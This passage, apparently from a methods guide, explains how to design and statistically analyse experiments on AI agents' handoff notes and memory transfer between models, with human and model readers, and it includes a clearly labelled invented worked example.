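The full-sentence invoice record contains more information than the terse one. It also gives the reason for leaving legacy_export unchanged and mentions that invoice.py used to round after every line. The experimenter can fix such a mismatch by changing either version. Adding "acct relies on it" to the terse version puts that fact in both, but the terse version is then no longer exactly what the agent wrote. Keeping "frozen (acct)" in the expanded version preserves the ambiguity but makes the sentence awkward. The first option is better for isolating the effect of style, and the second is better for testing an agent's real notes.

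A model that writes the expansion may also fix mistakes or add them. If the terse record reads "tests 43/43, fails = refund x2", the model might notice the contradiction and change 43 passing tests to 41, so readers of the expanded version never see the error they are supposed to catch. It might also turn "susp tax per line" into a confirmed cause, which would give those readers an error that the agent didn't make.

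Several precautions reduce this risk:

- Give the expanding model the record and the glossary, but not the files or the log, so that it can't look up missing facts.
- Tell it to preserve contradictions and uncertainty, and to mark any phrase that could mean two things.
- Have a second model or a person write another expansion independently. Where the two disagree, the original phrase is probably ambiguous.
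- Include a few trial records with obvious contradictions and check that they survive.

Even with these precautions, expanding some phrases will require choosing an interpretation. The experimenter can group questions about those phrases separately before seeing any results. If expansion improves answers only to those questions, readers probably benefited from the added interpretation. If it equally improves answers about facts that both versions state plainly, style is the more likely explanation.

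A company might want a model to expand and repair its agents' notes before an auditor reads them. This needs its own test, because the auditor would be checking the model's interpretation of the notes while the successor worked from the originals. The experimenter could plant errors in the terse notes and count how many are still visible after expansion. If the model corrected "43/43" without saying so, the notes would be easier to read, but the auditor wouldn't know that the agent had made a mistake.

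## Separating the quality of the notes from the ability of the reader

Because readers differ in ability, raw scores can make poor notes look good and good notes look poor.

*AgentBaton* describes a small model that watches an expensive model work and decides when a cheaper one can take over. In one test on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, Kimi K3 started the work and one of two cheaper models finished it. The cheaper model received the files and the complete history instead of notes.

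| Successor | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved after Kimi K3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.2% | 77.0% | 16.8 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 29.2% | 72.6% | 43.4 points |

Luna did better than Qwen in the third column, but Luna could already solve most of the tasks without Kimi's work. Qwen gained more than twice as much from that work, although comparing gains isn't entirely fair either, because Luna had less room to improve.

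### Recovered share

The recovered share, used earlier for KC and Budathoki's results, allows for both problems by comparing each reader with itself:

recovered share = (score with the record − score without it) ÷ (score with a fuller source − score without the record)

The fuller source can be the complete history or a reference note. Suppose two readers of the invoice record get these scores:

| Reader | No record | Record | Fuller source | Recovered share |
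|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 82% | 90% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 60% | 30/40 = 75% |

The strong reader scores 32 points higher with the record, but the weak reader gets a larger share of the benefit that the fuller source could have given it. The formula also works for effort, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

The ratio is unreliable when the fuller source hardly helps. If a reader solves 78 of 100 tasks without the record and 80 with the full history, solving 77 with the record gives a share of −50%. Solving four more tasks, for a total of 81, gives 150%. *The Handoff Tax*, a study of model switching by researchers at Amazon Web Services, uses a similar ratio and omits it for any group of tasks where the denominator is below five points. A stricter rule would also consider the margin of error. A denominator of 20 points with a standard error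 of 5 makes the share uncertain by about a quarter of its value, before counting the error in the numerator.

The formula can give a misleadingly high score when the full history harms the reader. In one condition of *The Handoff Tax*, GPT-5.6 Sol took over coding tasks from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol solved 79.7% with only the files, 67.5% with Luna's full history and 68.8% with a summary by Luna. The summary lowered Sol's score by almost as much as the full history did, but the formula gives −10.9 ÷ −12.2, or 89%, which would normally indicate an excellent summary. The experimenter should always check that the denominator has the right sign, and use a reference note as the fuller source if it doesn't.

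The full history can also be too long for a person to read. One solution is to give every reader a reference note instead. Another is to supply the log as a searchable file, as *AgentBaton* did in half of its comparisons. It told the successor what each field contained and suggested starting with the latest entries. People could use such a file too, but the models should then get the log in the same form. When Kimi K3 took over from Qwen three-quarters of the way through Qwen's usual run, it solved 50.4% of the DeepSWE tasks with the log in a file and 37.2% with the history in its prompt.

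### The crossed design

The recovered share adjusts for what a reader can do without the notes. It can't show whether the notes suit one reader in particular, because that takes notes by at least two writers. In a crossed design, every writer's notes go to every reader. Each score then has four parts:

score = overall average + writer's skill + reader's skill + fit between the two

With two models, A and B, there are four combinations. If A→B stands for the score when A wrote the notes and B read them, then:

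- A's advantage as a writer = ½ × [(A→A + A→B) − (B→A + B→B)]
- A's advantage as a reader = ½ × [(A→A + B→A) − (A→B + B→B)]
- own-notes advantage = ½ × [(A→A + B→B) − (A→B + B→A)]

Differences in skill cancel out in the last line, as they do in the formula for shared blind spots. The result is positive if models understand their own notes best.

The writers should all describe the same earlier work. If each model does its own work first, as in the nine writer-reader pairs that KC and Budathoki tested, a writer that leaves better files will seem to have left better notes. The experimenter can avoid this by saving one log and having every writer write notes from it. The drawback is that most writers then describe work they didn't do.

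People can take part as readers even if no person writes any notes. Suppose newcomers score 30 points below the models with A's notes but only 10 points below with B's. An experimenter who tested only A's notes might conclude that newcomers are just much worse at the task. Testing B's notes as well shows that 20 points of the gap depend on whose notes they read.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs of conversations instead of notes. One model gave every answer except the last, and the model receiving the conversation gave the last one. The study covered all 81 pairings of nine models, including each model with itself, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks: CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, and Multi-IF, in which instructions accumulate over three turns.

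For each of the 72 pairs of different models, the researchers compared the reader's score in that pair with its score when it had written the whole conversation itself. The difference was statistically significant in 16 pairs on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, while chance would produce about four on each. The researchers also estimated one number for each writer and one for each reader. Among pairs left out of the estimate, the sum of the two predicted 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. Most of the variation therefore depended on the writer and the reader separately, rather than on the particular pairing.

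Using a reader's score after its own earlier work as the baseline can be misleading, though. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano succeeded 33.3% of the time after its own turns and more often after every other model's, reaching 46.5% after Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Poor early turns of its own are a simpler explanation than an unusual ability to use other models' text. Experimenters should analyze the raw scores, including those for same-model pairs, before subtracting anything.

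### What happens to notes when the model changes

Goyal and Ray studied what happens to an agent's memory when its operator switches models, using a two-by-two crossed design with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model wrote up to 128 kilobytes of notes on the same 48 synthetic histories, and both then answered 160 questions per history using each set of notes. The questions covered plain facts, changes over time, contradictions, aliases and facts that had to be combined. The answers were random codes, so a reader without the notes would score about zero.

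| Source | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Full history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes. Goyal and Ray's main measure is the reader's score with inherited notes divided by its score with its own, after subtracting chance from both. They planned to use this ratio only when the reader scored at least 20 points above chance with its own notes, which was always the case. The ratio was about 72% for Qwen and 126% for Llama.

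The formulas above explain why the two directions differ. Qwen's advantage as a writer is 11.6 points, Llama's advantage as a reader is 2.0 points, and the own-notes advantage is 1.7 points, so the difference depends mostly on who wrote the notes. Someone who tested only Qwen as a reader would have seen a large benefit from its own notes and might have attributed it to familiarity, even though Qwen's notes were better for both models.

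Even the small advantage of a model's own notes depends on the measure. Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether readers would score more than five points lower with inherited notes than with their own, using their ratio averaged over both directions. On that measure, readers instead scored 1.5 points higher with inherited notes. The advantage reverses because the ratio weights the two directions differently from a plain difference in accuracy, so the data show no clear fit between a model and its own notes.

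With Qwen's notes, both readers answered about 47% of the questions correctly, which is a recovered share of 67% of Llama's score with the full history but only 52% of Qwen's. Llama looks better at using notes largely because it is worse at using a long history. A person who has trouble following the log would get a high share for the same reason, so the experimenter should report the scores alongside the share.

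#### Where the information was lost

To find out where the notes failed, Goyal and Ray had the models answer each question in three ways: with the notes as usual, with only the stored items that contained the answer, and with the original event. If answers improve with only those items, the reader had trouble finding them. If answers improve further with the original event, something went wrong in writing the notes. Goyal and Ray attribute any remaining errors to the reader or the question.

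| Stage | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the notes | 46.7 points | 80% |
| Finding the right part of the notes | 3.6 points | 6% |
| Reading and everything else | 8.1 points | 14% |

The 80% includes both facts missing from the notes and facts that are there but in a form the reader can't use, which earlier sections called misreading. But two other results suggest that missing content was the main cause. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's were longer. Qwen's accuracy also fell by 1.2 points when it rewrote Llama's notes in its own style. The reverse test is less informative, because Llama rewrote only 42% of the notes it was supposed to and dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites.

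Rewriting notes can't restore what the writer left out. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes until the new reader did at least 90% as well as it did with fresh notes of its own. Working from the notes alone, neither Qwen nor Llama managed this for any of the 48 histories. With the original history, Qwen succeeded for 34, but Llama failed every time because it reached its output limit before finishing. The original history is therefore worth keeping, but only if the model repairing the notes can finish working through it.

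#### A fixed schema and a search index

Goyal and Ray also had the models fill in a fixed schema, a list of claims in the form "project A, deadline, Friday", with the permitted relations set in advance. Changing the writer then hardly affected accuracy. Llama's went from 84.6% to 84.5%, and Qwen's stayed at 98.8%. This is the strongest evidence here that structure can make a record less dependent on its writer, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers designed the schema around the kinds of events in the histories, and readers looked up claims in it differently from how they read notes. In the invoice job, a schema could easily hold the number of failing tests, but it would hold the reason for abandoning Decimal only if someone had included a field for failed attempts.

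A long record may need a search system to select passages for the reader, which adds another possible cause of failure. When Goyal and Ray gave the models passages found by searching the history, accuracy was only 53% to 56%, mainly because the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. Updating the search model for the whole index raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but updating only half of the index raised it by 5.0. In a three-reader test, the experimenter should save the search results and give every reader the same passages, so that search failures are not mistaken for reader failures.

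The researchers also tried a quick check with 20 fixed questions. Its score tracked accuracy on the other 140 fairly well (correlation 0.86) but was off by about 10 points on average. The check can therefore detect a change of model that makes accuracy much worse, but it can't rank readers that are a few points apart. The main results come from only two small models and scripted histories that fit easily in their context windows, so larger models may lose less.

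### When the earlier model's history helps

Goyal and Ray's readers answered questions about a finished history, whereas *The Handoff Tax* tested whether successors could complete the work, using the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It paired a cheaper, weaker model with a stronger one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol). In each pair, the weaker model handed over to the stronger one in some runs and took over from it in others.

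The researchers switched models at seven points, the latest at the median length of the first model's own runs, and adjusted these points for the difficulty of the task. The successor always received the edited files, along with one of four things: the full history, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary by the incoming model, or only a notice that a previous agent had worked on the task. The 58,000 runs included those in which one model worked alone. The table shows the share of tasks solved, counting only tasks still in progress at the switch in all four conditions, so each model's score when working alone differs between the two directions.

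| Condition | Haiku → Opus | Luna → Sol | Opus → Haiku | Sol → Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Outgoing model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Incoming model's summary | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

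Removing the weaker model's history helped the stronger successor. Opus solved 3.1 percentage points more tasks with only the files than with Haiku's full history (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0), and Sol solved 12.2 points more (9.2 to 15.4). When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, Haiku solved 4.7 points fewer tasks without the history and Luna 5.6 fewer, and both intervals also exclude zero.

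A likely reason is that a weak model's history contains mistaken approaches, and a strong successor that reads them may continue them. A weak successor can follow a strong model's reasoning even when it couldn't have produced that reasoning itself. The step counts and expense partly fit this explanation. Without the stronger model's history, the weaker successors took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as they did with the outgoing model's summary, which suggests that they were rediscovering information that was in the history. The weaker model's history made each of the stronger model's steps more expensive, because the stronger model had to reread all that text.

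The files can mislead a strong successor too. Opus solved 72.4% of tasks when it inherited Haiku's files without any history, but 79.2% when it started from scratch. For Sol, the figures were 79.7% and 83.7%. Starting over was also cheaper for the Claude pair. A run cost $0.90, including what Haiku had already spent, compared with $1.61 when Opus continued from Haiku's full history. A three-reader test that includes a very strong reader should therefore add a fresh-start condition. Otherwise, a record that only helps the reader avoid bad files could seem to contain a lot of knowledge.

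Simply telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work made little difference. It solved 70.5% of tasks with this notice and 69.3% without it. Each configuration ran only once per task, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

The results also depend on when information arrives. In a set of tasks where the user reveals the requirements one at a time, Opus recovered 86% of its advantage over Haiku when it took over partway, even with Haiku's full history. Haiku recovered only 31% of that advantage when it took over from Opus. The model that finishes such a task is the first to see all the requirements, so it helps if the stronger model goes last. On difficult web searches, Sol recovered 96% of its advantage over Luna with Luna's full history, probably because the evidence Luna had found was still useful.

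#### The same pattern with logs in files

*AgentBaton* found a similar difference between the two directions. When Qwen 3.8 27B handed over to one of three stronger models, the stronger model usually did better with Qwen's log in a file than in its prompt. For handoffs three-quarters of the way through Qwen's usual run on DeepSWE, the file was better for all three, by 9 to 14 points. When GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 handed over to Qwen, Qwen usually did better with the log in its prompt. After an early handoff from Kimi, for example, Qwen solved 69.9% of tasks with the log in its prompt and 56.6% with the log in a file.

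GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. On DeepSWE, its history helped Qwen slightly less in the prompt than in a file, perhaps because GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reveal its full reasoning. Some writers' logs are therefore more complete than others', so recovered shares based on logs from different writers may not be comparable.

AgentBaton is mainly designed to choose the handoff point. The researchers trained it to look for a point where there is a working draft, feedback from running or testing it, and only local problems left to fix. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, it cut costs by an average of 65.9%, and in 12 of the 22 cases accuracy either improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value. When the researchers asked the stronger models to decide when to hand over, Kimi K3 never handed over, while GPT-5.6 Sol handed over on all 113 tasks. This is another reason to fix the stopping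 rule in advance.

#### Summaries by the outgoing and incoming models

*The Handoff Tax* found that successors did not do better with summaries written by their own model, which is evidence against the idea that models understand their own writing best. For the Claude pair, the outgoing model's summary was better in both directions, by 2.2 points when Opus took over and 3.0 when Haiku did, and both intervals exclude zero. For the GPT pair, the differences were 0.0 and −0.6 points. The researchers don't claim a general rule from these results.

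The result for Opus is more surprising, because Opus did better with a summary by the weaker Haiku than with an Opus summary of the same history. Perhaps a model describes its own work better than another model's. This design can't separate that effect from familiarity, since the outgoing model always summarized its own work. In a fuller version, Haiku and Opus would each summarize both models' histories, and both readers would get all four summaries.

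### Whether readers do best with their own model's notes

AgentBaton offers only indirect evidence on this question, because no model in it takes over from another copy of itself. Qwen did far worse when it ran alone, continuing its own work throughout, than when it took over from Kimi K3. Any benefit from continuing its own work was therefore small compared with the benefit of starting from better work.

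Studies of shared memory come closer to testing handoff notes. They usually give an agent lessons saved from past tasks, such as "check the output format before submitting", to use on a new task. These lessons differ from notes on an unfinished job, but they raise the same question of who can use them.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, found a clear advantage for a model's own memories. They tested two small models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems:

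| Reader | No memory | Own memories | Memories from Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 45.6% | 36.3% |

Both readers did worse with the larger model's memories than with no memories. Chang and colleagues think memories mix useful knowledge with the writer's personal habits. They got much better results, 71.6% and 53.9%, by comparing different models' attempts at the same problem and saving what separated good attempts from bad ones.

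But these main comparisons never give the larger model the smaller models' memories, so they can't separate how well the memories suit the reader from how well they are written. The larger model's lessons may also have depended on skills that the smaller models lacked. A model's own memories didn't always help. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama scored 73.0% without memories and 63.2% with its own.

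Other experiments found that memories from a different model can be useful. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), memories from a 122-billion-parameter model raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a spatial reasoning test from 54.1% to 63.5%.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with their own memories and with those of other models. GPT-5-mini solved 54.3% of tasks with its own memories, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's, 51.8% with DeepSeek V3.2's and 51.5% with none. DeepSeek also did best with its own, solving 51.1%, compared with 50.1% with GPT-5-mini's. The paper concludes that self-generated memories work best, but Qwen3-Coder solved 41.3% both with its own and with GPT-5-mini's. The paper gives no error margins for these differences, most of which are small.

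Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, found that the answer differed between two readers. All three work for a company that sells agent memory. They gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 four attempts at each of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. After each attempt, they told the model whether it had succeeded and, if not, what it should have done, and the model then saved a lesson. In a separate experiment, each model used the other's finished collection of lessons.

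| Reader | No memory | Own lessons | The other model's lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with Claude's lessons, which suggests that Claude was the better writer. But the comparison puts each model's own lessons at a disadvantage, because that collection started empty and grew during the test, while the other model's collection was already complete. By the fourth attempt, with each model using its own lessons, Mistral was solving 23 of the 97 tasks (about 24%) and Claude was solving 48 (about 49%).

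The own-notes formula makes these experiments easier to compare. The figures below for Khraishi and colleagues compare all nine same-model pairs with all 72 mixed pairs, which also cancels out differences in skill.

| Experiment | What the reader received | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Ray | Notes on the same histories | +1.7 points |
| BabelTele | Compressed versions of the same passages | −0.4 |
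| Khraishi and colleagues, CoQA | Earlier turns of a conversation | −0.4 |
| Khraishi and colleagues, Multi-IF | Earlier turns of a conversation | −2.0 |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek | Lessons from each model's own work | +1.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder | Lessons from each model's own work | +0.8 |
| Tablan and colleagues, all attempts | Lessons from each model's own work | −1.8 |
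| Tablan and colleagues, fourth attempt | Lessons from each model's own work | +6.4 |

Most of these figures are within two points of zero, and their signs vary. The exception rests on a single attempt at each task with the models' own lessons. It can also be explained without any difference in the writing, because Claude's lessons correct Claude's own mistakes and so should help Claude even if another model understands them just as easily. The BabelTele test and Goyal and Ray's experiment, in which both writers worked from the same source, showed no clear advantage.

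If a successor running the same model outscores the other readers, that is weak evidence that the notes contain a private shorthand. The successor may be more capable, or the notes may deal with problems that only that model has.

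## Analysing the results: a worked example

Suppose an experimenter stops an agent at 60 handoff points, each in a different job. A same-model successor, a cross-model reader and newcomers attempt every job under four conditions, and no person sees the same job twice. The expanded record is a full-sentence version of the agent's terse one, and people can search the full history as a file. This invented data set gives the percentage of jobs that each kind of reader finishes:

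| Reader | No record | Terse record | Expanded record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model successor | 40 | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| Cross-model reader | 30 | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| Newcomers | 20 | 28 | 50 | 55 |

The recovered share, which is the gain from the record divided by the gain from the full history, gives a different picture:

| Reader | Terse record | Expanded record |
|---|---|---|
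| Same-model successor | 30/40 = 0.75 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| Cross-model reader | 18/35 = 0.51 | 28/35 = 0.80 |
| Newcomers | 8/35 = 0.23 | 30/35 = 0.86 |

With the terse record, the newcomers score 42 points below the successor. The gap was already 20 points with no record, so the notes account for only the other 22. The terse record adds 30 points to the successor's score but only 8 to the newcomers', while the expanded record adds 32 to the successor's and 30 to the newcomers'. Expanding the record therefore removes 20 of the 22 points, so terseness seems to be the main reason the newcomers gained so little from the terse notes.

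This is easy to miss in the raw scores, because the newcomers still trail by 22 points with the expanded record. But their share of 0.86 doesn't mean they use the record better than the models do, because it would also be about 0.80 if one or two fewer newcomers had succeeded.

The cross-model reader's share rises from 0.51 to 0.80, so the shorthand seems to hinder another model too. We still don't know whether the writer's model has a private shorthand, because testing that requires notes from a second writer.

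### Questions and planted errors

Separate groups of readers answer 20 questions about each record and look for planted errors. In the invented results below, d′ measures how well readers tell false statements from true ones, taking false alarms into account.

| Reader | Correct answers, terse | Correct answers, expanded | d′, terse | d′, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model successor | 84% | 86% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
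| Cross-model reader | 70% | 83% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Newcomers | 44% | 78% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Both sets of results fit the explanation that terseness is the problem. Expanding the records hardly changed the successor's results but greatly improved the newcomers'. With the expanded records, the newcomers flagged more of the errors (58%, up from 30%) and fewer of the true statements (12%, down from 20%), so they had not just become more suspicious.

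### A result that doesn't fit

Before the runs, the experimenter marked eight of the 20 questions because they concern phrases that the expansion had to interpret, such as "frozen (acct)". The other 12 concern facts that both versions state plainly. Here are the newcomers' answers again, split into these groups:

| Questions | Terse record | Expanded record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 about plainly stated facts | 62% | 68% |
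| 8 about interpreted phrases | 17% | 93% |

Almost all of the improvement is on the eight questions for which the expansion may have added information. The newcomers may have needed that information more than full sentences. Restyling notes for a new reader did not help the models that Goyal and Ray tested, so this rival explanation is worth checking properly.

The best next step is to give new people a third version of the record that adds the missing information in shorthand, such as "legacy_export frozen, acct relies on it". If they answer about 78% of the questions correctly, the added information explains the improvement, and agents can keep their shorthand as long as they write down their reasons. If they answer only about 44% correctly, the improvement depends on the full sentences.

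The experimenter should also compare the interpretations with the writer's log, because a confident expansion could be wrong. A fresh successor should then try the eight questions without any notes, to check whether the answers can be guessed.

### Result patterns and their rival explanations

Other combinations of results can mislead in similar ways.

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanation | What to check |
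|---|---|---|---|
| Only the same-model successor finishes the work | The notes use a private shorthand | The successor is more capable and hardly needs the notes | Its score with no record, and notes by a second writer |
| All readers answer the questions correctly, but only the models resume the work | People understand the notes but can't act on them | The questions drew people's attention to facts they would have overlooked, or people had too little time | Answers to an open question, and people's score with the full history |
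| All readers resume the work, but none finds the errors | Nobody can inspect these notes | Readers took the right facts from the files, or nobody had the evidence needed to catch the errors | Which files readers opened, and whether an expert with the same evidence catches the errors |
| All readers do equally well with and without the record | The notes are useless | The files contain the answers, or the notes save effort without changing success | Code comments and test names, then steps and minutes |
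| People flag more errors than the models | People are better inspectors | People also flag more true statements | False alarms and d′ |
| Every reader fails, even with the full history | The notes are bad | The writer never found a crucial fact, or the task is too hard | A reference note |
| Only the strongest reader does worse with the record | It can't understand the notes | It understands them and follows the writer's mistaken approach | A fresh start without the writer's files |

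Sometimes a problem shows only in what the reader does. Li and colleagues saw readers repeat a completed address update in one order task, where only the final report remained to be submitted. Claude checked the order and submitted the report. Qwen repeated the update and never submitted the report, although it did submit one when it worked from the recent transcript. Asking a fresh copy of Qwen whether the update was complete would help show whether Qwen had misread the record or had understood it but failed to act on it.

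### How precise the results are

So far, the example has treated every percentage as exact. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for the uncertainty in such scores. With 60 independent handoff points per cell and success near 50%, they give:

| Quantity | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One score | √(0.25/60) = 6.5 points | ±13 points |
| Difference between two scores | √(2 × 0.25/60) = 9.1 points | ±18 points |
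| Difference between two gains | √(4 × 0.25/60) = 12.9 points | ±25 points |

The margins for the invented scores are slightly smaller, because some of the scores are far from 50%. Expansion raised the newcomers' success by 22 points, give or take 17, so it almost certainly helped them. It raised the successor's by 2 points, give or take 16. The difference between these gains is 20 points, with a margin of 24, so expansion may have helped both readers equally. Similarly, the successor's recovered share with the terse record is 0.52 higher than the newcomers', but the margin is about 0.54, so the two shares could be equal.

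Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. Adapted to a difference between two gains, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of handoff points per cell, V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four success rates, and δ is the difference to detect. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the invented scores, V is 0.86 and δ is 0.20, so the experimenter would need about 170 handoff points per cell instead of 60.

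The successor's gain of 2 points also doesn't prove that terseness doesn't hurt its performance, since the true gain could be as large as 18. To claim that two conditions are equivalent, the experimenter has to decide in advance what difference is negligible, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

Very small groups need different formulas. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the usual intervals, and those from resampling the data, are too narrow when there are only tens of data points. Suppose newcomers catch none of 12 planted errors of one kind. The usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that no newcomer would ever catch one. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single percentages, runs from 0% to 24%.

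For measures that aren't simple averages, they recommend Bayesian intervals. To get one for the recovered share, a program can draw thousands of plausible values for the three scores, calculate the share each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### Pairing the results by handoff point

The margins above are calculated as if the scores in different cells were unrelated. But every condition uses the same 60 handoff points, and a hard job is hard with either version of the record. The experimenter can remove much of this shared variation by calculating the difference in scores at each handoff point and averaging the differences.

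KC and Budathoki compared their conditions this way at 181 handoff points. Qwen solved 16 only with the summary and 7 only without it, and the outcome was the same in both conditions at the other 158. The difference is therefore (16 − 7)/181, or 5.0 percentage points, with a margin of about 5. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would have doubled the margin to about 10.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired difference between two models usually has about the same variance as one model's score. If this held for the invented test, the margin for a difference between two scores would fall from 18 points to 13, and the margin for a difference between two gains would fall from 25 to 18. The required number of handoff points would fall from 170 to about 85.

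Pairing will probably help less with human readers. Different newcomers read the terse and expanded versions of a job, so the difference between their results also reflects their skills. This is still better than comparing results from different jobs.

### Repeating runs

A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same notes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. With 60 tasks instead of 500, this noise would be almost three times as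 large.

One of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times. Repeating runs can therefore also show whether a record makes success more reliable. The agents kept their whole history, so the figures don't include any extra variation from writing and reading summaries.

Repeated runs reduce this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from choosing a limited number of jobs. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Paired comparisons can benefit more from repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11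 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, 8 for a paired test, and 2 to 4 for a paired test that averages many answers.

Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

The experimenter should average the five runs at each of the 60 handoff points and analyse the 60 averages, because the 300 runs aren't independent results. With human readers, the equivalent of repeated runs is to give each combination of job and version to several people.

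### Grouping by task

Handoff points from the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. Survey researchers measure the cost of such grouping with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of handoff points per task, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If the 60 handoff points came from 20 tasks, three per task, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2. The 60 points would then give as much information as 30 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 18 to 25 percentage points.

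Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on real benchmarks. When a small model answered 100 mathematics problems that each came from a different template, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The effect was smaller for coding tasks, where 40 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 random ones.

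A common solution is to resample whole tasks, rather than single handoff points, when calculating an interval. Li and colleagues resampled whole repositories for the code-location tasks, and also checked their continuation results by resampling families of related tasks. But this method fails when there are very few groups. With two repositories, Qiu's 95% intervals contained the true score just 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. It is better to use many tasks with one handoff point each, or to estimate ρ from earlier results before choosing the tasks. In Qiu's coding test, results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision nearly as well as results from ten.

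The question column has the same problem, since 20 questions about each of 60 records are not 1,200 independent questions. Results are also grouped by person if each person does several jobs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends considering mixed models, which separate the difficulty of the questions from an AI model's inconsistency on the same question. A similar analysis could estimate how much results vary between jobs and between people, but it needs more assumptions than a plain average, and the experimenter should state them.

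### Fixing the analysis in advance

With three readers, four conditions and three tasks, the experimenter can make hundreds of comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose the main ones before seeing any results. In the invented test, the main comparison could be whether expansion helps newcomers more than it helps the successor. Everything else would be exploratory, including the split between the two groups of questions.

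Goyal and Ray's plan for their memory study is a good example. It named four tests, the expected direction of each, and a threshold of five points. It also set the rules for excluding data and treated each of the 48 histories as one data point, however many questions it had. To account for running four tests, they used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, can apply this correction to every pair of models, including pairs the user might prefer not to report.

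Goyal and Ray also found a fault in their set-up while planning. They first calculated that they needed 248 histories, because the scores in the pilot varied so much. The variation came from a note-writing procedure that kept only 46% of the necessary evidence. After they fixed it, 48 histories were enough. They also recorded their departures from the plan. For example, they first ran a simpler test instead of resampling the histories as planned. They later did the resampling and reached the same decisions.

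The plan should include a comparison where no difference is expected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model for this purpose. In a three-reader test, the experimenter could split the successor's runs at random into two groups and analyse them as if they came from different readers. If clear differences keep appearing across many random splits, something is wrong with the analysis. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the invented test, the 18-point margin should be at least 30 points.

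### What a report of the test must state

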